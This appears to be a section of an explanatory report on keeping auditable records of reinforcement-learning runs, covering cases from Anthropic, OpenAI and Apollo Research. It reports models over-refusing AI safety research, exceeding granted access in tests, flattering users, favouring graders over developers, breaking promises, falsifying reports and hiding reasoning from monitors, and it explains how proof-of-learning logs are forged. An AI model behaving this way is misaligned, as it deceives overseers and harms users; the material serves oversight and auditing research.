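Anthropic has also started from a known fault in the reward and considered its possible effects. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. If the reward source has access to the reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well. For example, if a judge lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions cheating on a test, the model can raise its reward by cheating without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the reasoning away from the reward source.

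In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to reward code in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes came from computer use through a screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases, preference models, which score responses by learned human or AI preferences, also received the reasoning. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

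To give these figures, Anthropic must have known which environment each episode came from and what input that environment passed to its reward code. If it had stored only scores, it might have found the bug in the current code but couldn't have identified the affected episodes or earlier models.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed the model's reasoning much, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. One relevant test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. On episodes with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, up from about 0% for earlier models. But its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had the same error, so this doesn't compare an affected model with an unaffected one.

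In an earlier comparison, Anthropic found that Opus 4.5, which it doesn't list as affected, mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. One would expect this drop if exposure had taught the model to leave things out. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Anthropic had proposed other explanations before it reported the larger error. Both models had learned partly from reasoning written by earlier Claude models, and both sometimes reasoned in the visible answer instead.

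Past rewards can also persist when a new model trains on older models' reasoning. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of previous models, which had learned from still older ones. The chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. As in the goblin case, a developer could not find every reward that shaped the model from the records of one run alone.

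### Redwood's criticism and its two checks

Anthropic had disclosed an earlier error of this kind in Opus 4.6 in February. That error exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly late in training. All the affected episodes involved simulated requests for long reports on topics related to misuse.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that the repetition matters more than the damage to any one model, and that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the earlier error. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) Redwood argues that a developer's safety tests become hard to trust if the developer can't make sure that training follows its own plan. It grants that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on readable reasoning, and that the company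 is probably more careful with the parts of its safety plan that matter more to it. One of Redwood's writers guesses that these accidents are not the main reason Claude models leave some of their thinking unwritten.

In an appendix that it labels speculation, Redwood suggests two ways to catch such errors. One is to have a person read 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward function or reward model. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that at least one example does is

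1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%.

To recognise the error, a reviewer would have to know that reasoning shouldn't be there. For an error in 0.01% of episodes, the chance of seeing one in a sample of 100 falls to about 1%, and a reviewer would need to read some 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance. Redwood suggests giving extra attention to especially influential parts of training, such as the end, where the smaller error was concentrated.

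Checking whether the scorer received the model's reasoning requires a record of the scorer's exact input, after the software had selected and formatted the text. A stored rollout is not enough, because it contains the reasoning whether or not the scorer received it.

Redwood also suggests altering the reasoning in a random sample of episodes, leaving everything else unchanged, and scoring them again. A scorer that can't see the reasoning should return the same score. To do this with stored rollouts, the developer needs the full episodes with the reasoning marked off from the actions and the answer, the original scores, and a working copy of the reward source in the version that produced those scores. A version number on every sample is useful here too, because it identifies which version to run. If the scorer runs code, the developer also needs the files and programs that the code tested.

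If the scorer is a judge that sometimes gives different verdicts on the same input, the developer has to look for more changes than chance alone would produce. Grouping the changes by environment would make the fault easier to find, since those caused by exposed reasoning would all come from the same few environments.

The two checks can give different results. A program that receives the reasoning but uses only the final answer would pass the rescoring test, because its score never changes. Inspecting its inputs would still show that it receives the reasoning, which could affect the score if the program were later edited. Rescoring is easier to automate on a large scale, so it is better for finding rare errors.

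Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours of work, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks to build. But a developer may not have a representative sample of the run's environments before it starts. Anthropic already reviews environments in advance for exploitable rewards and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward, but it hasn't measured how well that review works.

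### Several changes at once in GPT-4o

OpenAI had much more trouble isolating a cause in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI first attributed the behaviour to putting too much weight on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is less definite. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback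 had probably made the shift larger, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and two separate changes to training each shift the balance by 0.2 toward flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.1 after either change alone, so testing them one at a time would reveal no problem. Together, they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, and training starts to favor it.

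To find out which changes mattered, OpenAI could have retrained the model with each of the eight possible combinations of the three changes, which would take 24 runs with three seeds each. Neither account reports such an experiment. Logs could have narrowed the search with much less compute. If they recorded each rollout's score from every signal and the weights used to combine the scores, a developer could compare flattering and candid answers to the same prompts, as OpenAI later did for goblins. The comparison would show whether the feedback signal scored flattering answers higher and whether its weight was large enough to override the primary signal. It wouldn't capture the effect of memory or new data, which can change the model's answers without changing how the rewards score them.

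OpenAI also didn't test for sycophancy before release. Its other test results looked good, as did trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI needed only the previous version's weights to undo the release, so an export checkpoint was enough.

### Four stages of one o3 run

A developer that keeps weights from several points in a run can apply a new test to all of them later. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. OpenAI collaborated on the work with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The earliest and latest checkpoints had already appeared in a 2025 study.

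The question was whether reinforcement learning had taught the model to do whatever it believed its grader (the process that scores it) would reward. This is hard to observe, because a model that aims to please its grader and one that does what its developers want behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave copies of each checkpoint false beliefs in which the two disagreed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which stated that the grader rewarded one coding style and another party preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences exchanged. If G is the grader, D the other party and f the style, the measure is

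gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D doesn't − rate of f when D prefers f and G doesn't.

A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other party. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The law served as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code. Combining the six possible pairs of parties with three style choices and two directions gave 36 trained copies of each of the four checkpoints, or 144 in all.

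Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favor of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that later checkpoints absorb any document better. Longer reasoning might also have given later checkpoints more chance to recall the documents, but the researchers concluded that neither this nor several other explanations accounted for the change. The growth was clear on short Python problems but mixed on two of the four main tests.

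In a further experiment, the documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
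| early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test that asked the model to falsify reports gave a similar pattern. Reading the model's reasoning would have been less informative. On tests designed to provoke thoughts about graders, two checkpoints from the run differed little in how often they mentioned graders (30% to 32% of transcripts) or acted to please them (39% to 42%). How much the tendency appears to grow therefore depends on how one measures it.

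Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models with known behaviours. Redwood had trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flawed rewards. On one coding style, this version showed an average gap of 86 points, against 33 for the original. This comparison comes closer to isolating a cause than the o3 results because the two models differ only in the added training. In a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The method did less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

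The o3 comparison shows when the tendency grew, but it doesn't identify which reward made it grow. Anything that changed in the run between two checkpoints could have caused the growth, including the mix of tasks and the graders. A log of the reward versions and prompts used in each interval would leave fewer possible causes.

### Which checkpoints to keep

Export checkpoints are enough for a study like this because the new training starts from the weights alone. Keeping the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at four points in a run takes about 560 GB, less than the 840 GB needed for a single recovery checkpoint. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, recommends auditing checkpoints during training and not only after release.

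More checkpoints allow a finer search. Suppose a developer saves the weights every 100 steps of a 10,000-step run, using 14 TB of storage, and a behaviour appears during the run and persists. By testing the middle checkpoint and then repeatedly halving the remaining interval, the developer can find the 100 steps in which the behaviour appeared after about seven tests, then examine the rollouts and rewards from those steps. Stored rollouts alone are enough to find when the behaviour appeared if it shows up on the training prompts. With checkpoints, the developer can also test prompts that nobody had thought of during the run.

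Anthropic compared successive snapshots of Opus 4.6 to check whether the model was hiding its abilities as training proceeded. Out of about 200 tasks, it found eight on which a later snapshot did clearly worse than an earlier one. Five involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. On three of those five, the later snapshots often refused to answer. A version trained without safeguards still scored well on these three, so the ability had survived. Anthropic had no clear explanation for the drops on the other two, although a brief look suggested harmless variation. It could not have found any of these drops with only the final model, because it would have had no earlier scores to compare.

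To prove that one reward caused a behaviour, a developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint and train again without that reward. For the goblins, this would mean restoring a recovery checkpoint from before the Nerdy reward took effect and continuing training with and without it, using several seeds for each. OpenAI reports no such run. Measuring the result would take little compute. If one version mentioned goblins in 0.1% of its responses and the other in 0.2%, about 23,500 responses from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the training would take much more compute, and it would require a complete checkpoint saved before anyone knew to look for the behaviour, which a system that overwrites its only recovery checkpoint would not have.

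A developer can sometimes test part of the explanation without retraining. Earlier Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research, and Anthropic suspected that they were reacting to certain features of the requests' phrasing. It showed that these features affected the refusal rate, then corrected an imbalance between training datasets. Opus 4.6 refused 14% of such requests, compared with around 60% for its predecessors. The experiment established that the phrasing triggered refusals, but the lower rate is weaker evidence that the imbalance had taught the models to react to it, because Anthropic had changed much else in the meantime.

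## Whether an outsider can check the record of a run

In most of these cases, the developer investigated its own records and reported what it found. A regulator, customer or independent researcher who wants to rely on such a report needs to know whether the developer kept a record and whether that record is accurate. A record can be wrong without anyone intending it. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May 2026 and found that the company's summary of a survey had counted a missing response as a negative one.

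### What a commitment proves

Changing one bit of a file changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore *commit* to a checkpoint, a dataset or a reward model by giving its hash to an outside party, such as a regulator or a public timestamping service, without revealing the file. If the developer later hands over the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file is the same one.

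A hash deposited at step 400 proves that the file existed by then and hasn't changed since, while one deposited after the run proves only that the file hasn't changed since that later date. In the triangle problem from Claude Opus 4.6's training, for example, the answer key listed 48 instead of 24. If a developer corrected such an error after training and then hashed the key, the hash would match the file, but the file would no longer show what the model had learned from. If the developer had deposited a hash of the original key before training, the corrected key would not match it.

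A run produces a huge number of records, but the developer can link them in a hash chain:

new hash = H(previous hash, new record),

where H is the hash function. Changing any record changes every later hash, so sending the latest hash to an outsider once a day commits the developer to everything before it. Another arrangement, the Merkle tree, hashes the records in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until one remains. The developer can then prove that a particular rollout belongs to a committed set of a million by revealing that rollout and 20 hashes. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, suggest such a tree for showing an auditor only the data that a check requires. Short entries need extra protection. Someone who expects β to be 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 can hash all three and see which one matches, so the developer should add a long random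 number to the entry before hashing it.

Some research code already keeps records of this kind. The checklist in *FSPO* (2026), which reports GRPO experiments, includes the source code version, whether the code had unsaved changes, a hash of the configuration and a receipt from the evaluator. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a hash chain that covers every environment step and every optimizer update. A separate program replays each recorded action from the recorded seed and checks that the environment returns exactly the same state and reward.

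The paper warns that these checks can't show that the logging program recorded the run accurately or that the claimed training procedure produced the record. They also don't certify the state of the optimizer or the random-number generators. A developer could commit on time to a reward model that the trainer never used. To rule that out, an auditor has to check that the committed inputs produce the committed weights.

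### Replaying a segment

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed such a check for settling disputes over who trained a model. The developer saves the weights at intervals during training and logs the data used in each step, hashes of that data, and the settings. The developer then encrypts the log for the auditor, signs it and has it timestamped. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives a compact definition of a valid log. For every pair of successive entries,

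distance(next saved weights, result of applying the update rule to the current weights and data) ≤ tolerance.

To check steps 401 to 500, the auditor loads the weights from step 400, obtains the batches listed in the log and compares their hashes with the committed ones. The auditor then runs the 100 updates with the logged settings and measures how far the result is from the saved weights at step 500. Rounding usually prevents an exact match, so the auditor has to allow some difference. Choi and colleagues measure it relative to how far the weights moved:

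error = distance(replayed end, saved end) / average of [distance(start, replayed end), distance(start, saved end)].

If the weights moved about 10 units during the segment and the replay ends 0.5 units from the saved checkpoint, the error is about 5% of the distance moved.

Replaying a whole run would take as much compute as training it, so the auditor checks a sample. Jia and colleagues choose the largest updates in each epoch, because honest updates tend to be small and errors in a forged log are easier to detect in large updates. Random selection is harder for the developer to anticipate. Suppose a run has 100 segments and the auditor replays 20 of them at random. The chance of catching at least one falsified segment is about 90% if the developer falsified ten, but 20% if the developer falsified only one.

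Passing the test doesn't prove that the log is the only possible one. As *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out, the distance reduces billions of weights to one number, so several checkpoints may fall within the tolerance. Saving weights less often reduces storage but, according to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), makes verification less accurate.

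### Forged transcripts

Researchers have found several ways to forge a proof-of-learning log. A forger can choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the final model, or design training examples whose gradients push the weights toward it. Reordering ordinary examples can have a similar effect. A forger can also join the beginning of one run to the end of another and fill the gap with averages of the two models. This hides whatever the second run learned before the join.

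Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer must convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced the weights, even if the developer could afford to spend any feasible amount of computation on cheating. Their protocol calculates the random seed from the data:

seed = H(hashes of all the examples, a number chosen by the developer).

The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single example reshuffles everything, so a forger can't design an example for a particular moment in training.

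They also use the fact that a model temporarily memorizes what it has just seen. For each example, they calculate

memorization = average loss on held-out examples − loss on this example.

A model's memory of a training example usually peaks at the first checkpoint after it trains on that example and then fades. In tests on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, averaged checkpoints lacked the peak, and joined runs showed no memory of data from before the join. Testing 1% of the examples and checking the seed took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

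The same measurement can reveal skipped data. Suppose the auditor picks a level of newly gained memorization that 10% of held-out examples fall below. If the developer trained on every listed example, perhaps 2% of those examples fall below that level. If the developer secretly skipped half of them, about 6% do, which is the average of 2% and 10%. Dividing 6% by 10% gives an upper bound of 60% on the share skipped. The auditor can use this bound to choose which segments to replay, though it doesn't prove that any data is missing.

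Secretly added data is harder to find because the auditor can't test examples that don't appear in the log. Replaying an affected segment revealed additions, including one where 5% extra data came from a different source. The protocol can still miss a modest addition confined to a few segments, or a small direct change to the weights, and either could give the model a hidden behavior.

The auditor may also have different GPUs, which round differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the developer calculates at high precision, rounds each result to a lower precision and logs the direction of rounding when the result is nearly halfway between two values. With rounding to whole numbers, for example, the developer's GPU might get 2.4999 and the auditor's 2.5001. The developer rounds down and logs it, and the auditor does the same, so both get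 2. The auditor ignores the developer's choice when its own result is close to a representable value, because copying the choice there could cause an error. If the developer got 2.0001 and the auditor 1.9999, rounding both down would give 2 and 1.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Choi and colleagues state that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist in advance. A developer can commit to the prompts before training, but not to responses that the policy hasn't generated yet. Their variant for data that arrives in batches calculates a new seed for each batch. In reinforcement learning the developer also generates the batch, so it could generate several and commit only to the most convenient one.

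To replay steps 401 to 500 in full, an outsider would have to regenerate the rollouts. This requires the reward source and nearly everything in a recovery checkpoint, including the current β, the random-number states and the waiting rollouts. Asynchronous runs also need a record of the order in which rollouts finished. Without deterministic software, rounding can change the rollouts and lead to a quite different model, as in Feng and colleagues' runs. A tolerance wide enough to accept genuine runs might therefore also accept many forged ones.

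A checkpoint that omits training state can make an honest developer look dishonest. Choi and colleagues define replay as a function of the weights, data and settings, but replaying a run that used Adam also requires the optimizer's moment estimates. If the auditor sets these to zero but keeps the correct step counter, the first updates will be too large, and a short segment could fail the comparison even though the log is accurate.

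Reinforcement learning usually starts from an already trained model, so the origin of that model also matters. Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for the starting weights, and the chance that an honest chain of proofs passes is the product of the chances for its parts. If each of three stages passes 95% of the time, the whole chain passes about 86% of the time. An auditor would need another chain to verify how a reward model was trained.

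### Checking a run with its stored rollouts

The auditor can avoid most of these problems by accepting the stored rollouts as given. The update then resembles supervised training on a fixed set of examples, and rounding can no longer change the text. The auditor can still make several checks.

| Check | What the auditor needs | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the updates | complete checkpoints before and after, the reference policy, and the rollouts in the order used | these rollouts and scores produce these weights |
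| Score the rollouts again | the committed reward source and its exact input | the logged reward source gives these scores |
| Recalculate token probabilities | the weights of each policy version that generated a rollout | that policy could plausibly have written the text |
| Repeat the tool calls | the saved files and programs | the recorded tool results are reproducible |

An auditor can detect a false claim about which reward model version was used by rescoring a small sample of rollouts. Only rollouts that the two versions score differently can show which one the trainer used. If the versions disagree on 5% of rollouts, a sample of 100 will include at least one disagreement 99.4% of the time. The auditor would need a larger sample if the judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same rollout.

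Recalculating probabilities takes much less time than generating the text, because a model can process a finished response in one pass. Prime Intellect relied on this speed in its 2025 run INTELLECT-2, where machines outside the company's control generated the rollouts. Using a method called TOPLOC, each machine sent its text with a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values. A checker then processed the text again and tested whether the values matched within a tolerance, which could reveal a machine that had used the wrong model.

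All four checks can succeed even if the developer selected the rollouts dishonestly. Suppose the policy generates 32 responses to each prompt, and the developer discards the 16 that criticize the company. The remaining responses are genuine, their scores are correct and they produce the recorded weights. To detect the selection, the auditor needs a log of every generation request, committed as the requests happen. If the log contains 3,200 responses and the trainer used 1,600, the developer has to account for the other 1,600. Many will have been dropped for ordinary reasons, such as exceeding an age limit or belonging to a group with identical rewards. But a developer that controls the generation machines could leave requests out of the log.

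An auditor with no training records can learn much less. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tries to infer from a model's token probabilities whether training included a particular prompt. The method requires the base model or a close equivalent, and a way to check whether a response is correct. Prompts that the base model already answered well are hard to detect because they caused little further learning. Even a perfectly accurate result would show only whether the run included the prompt, not which reward it used.

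### What the law requires

Developers can keep all these records, but none of the main laws on advanced models appears to require them to save complete checkpoints or record the reward version for each rollout.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to letting an outsider check the record of a run. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. It must describe the training methods, the main design choices, what the model is designed to optimize for, the type and origin of the data, and the computing power used. For models that pose systemic risk, it must also cover adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. A voluntary code of practice provides a form for this information, and companies that sign the code agree to keep the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. To describe what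 the model is designed to optimize for, a developer could probably just say that training rewarded correct answers and human preferences, without mentioning that it had replaced the reward model ten times.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish but must keep the unredacted information for five years. This requirement preserves what a developer wrote about its safety measures, but it doesn't oblige the developer to keep the state of a training run.

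New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to a November 2026 summary by the trade publication The Paypers, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits may give developers a reason to keep better records, but an audit of whether a developer followed its own framework would cover reward versions only if the framework mentions them.

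### What METR could see

Until such audits begin, outside reviewers mostly depend on what a developer agrees to show them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions, and the changes they made after its feedback didn't affect their conclusions.

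The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Even their limited access let them see examples missing from the public version, which suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

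A reviewer can't make any of the checks in the table from a report alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that the particular training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden misalignment that affects a model's behavior in general. A reviewer with the training records could look for evidence against this claim, for example by inspecting a random sample of what the reward code received. With only the report, the reviewer has to judge the claim from Anthropic's description of training.

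METR had much wider access for two publications in November 2026. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used the private report and extensive unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the assessment contained redactions.

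Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies develop AI faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. If Anthropic gave hashes of the redacted material to an outside party, a later reviewer could at least confirm that they had received the same files.

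In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded outside evaluators access similar to employees', including for assessing training pipelines. This access could include the records of individual runs. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that the company can revoke any power METR holds. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies. Commitments held outside the company would partly answer the objection, because a different auditor could later repeat a check on the same files. But the commitments wouldn't give that auditor a right to see the files.

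### Reasons not to keep everything

Storage is the easiest objection to answer. For the 70-billion-parameter policy in earlier examples, saving a complete checkpoint every 100 steps of a 10,000-step run takes 84 TB. If each update uses 4,096 responses of 8,000 tokens, the tokens and log-probabilities for the whole run add only 2.6 TB. At $20 per terabyte per month, keeping all of it would cost about $1,700 a month. Longer episodes and saved tool environments would cost more. The developer could reduce the bill by committing to every segment, letting the auditor choose 20 at random soon afterwards, and keeping only the checkpoints at both ends of each, which would take at most 34 TB. The auditor must choose after the commitment, or the developer would know which segments it could falsify without being caught. This sample would be enough for an audit, but it wouldn't let the developer return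 to an arbitrary earlier step.

Trade secrets are a harder problem, because prompts, reward code and rollouts reveal much of how a developer trains its models. Jia and colleagues let a developer publish hashes of private data and show the auditor only the examples that a replay needs. Replaying 5% of each epoch's steps over three epochs would reveal about 14% of the dataset. Choi and colleagues suggest giving the auditor only hashes. The developer would supply the full data and weights to an isolated cluster that both sides trust, and the checks would run there. Both schemes still require the developer to supply secret material.

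Records of human preferences can contain users' conversations as well as their ratings. Keeping them longer increases the harm from a leak and may conflict with data-protection law. EU law limits how long companies may store personal data and often lets people demand its deletion. A developer can replace names with random identifiers and delete text when required, while keeping the reward version, the score and the protected hash. The auditor could then see that a record existed, but couldn't score it again. A dishonest developer might use privacy as an excuse to delete awkward records, so the log should also give the date and reason for each deletion.

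Every stored checkpoint is another copy of the model that someone could steal. Early checkpoints may be especially risky if they have strong abilities but haven't yet had safety training. Developers can encrypt old checkpoints, keep them offline and divide the key among several people. These precautions delay an auditor's access, which matters little for an investigation months after training. Rollout logs can be dangerous too if they contain working cyberattacks or instructions for making weapons, so they need similar protection.

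Deleting records is also risky, because developers can't always predict which ones they will need. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The scan missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic noticed only while preparing material for outside review by METR. That set contained a fourth incident from seven months earlier. Because Anthropic had kept its transcripts, it could then search about 481 million of them, including some from reinforcement-learning environments, and it found no other case as severe.
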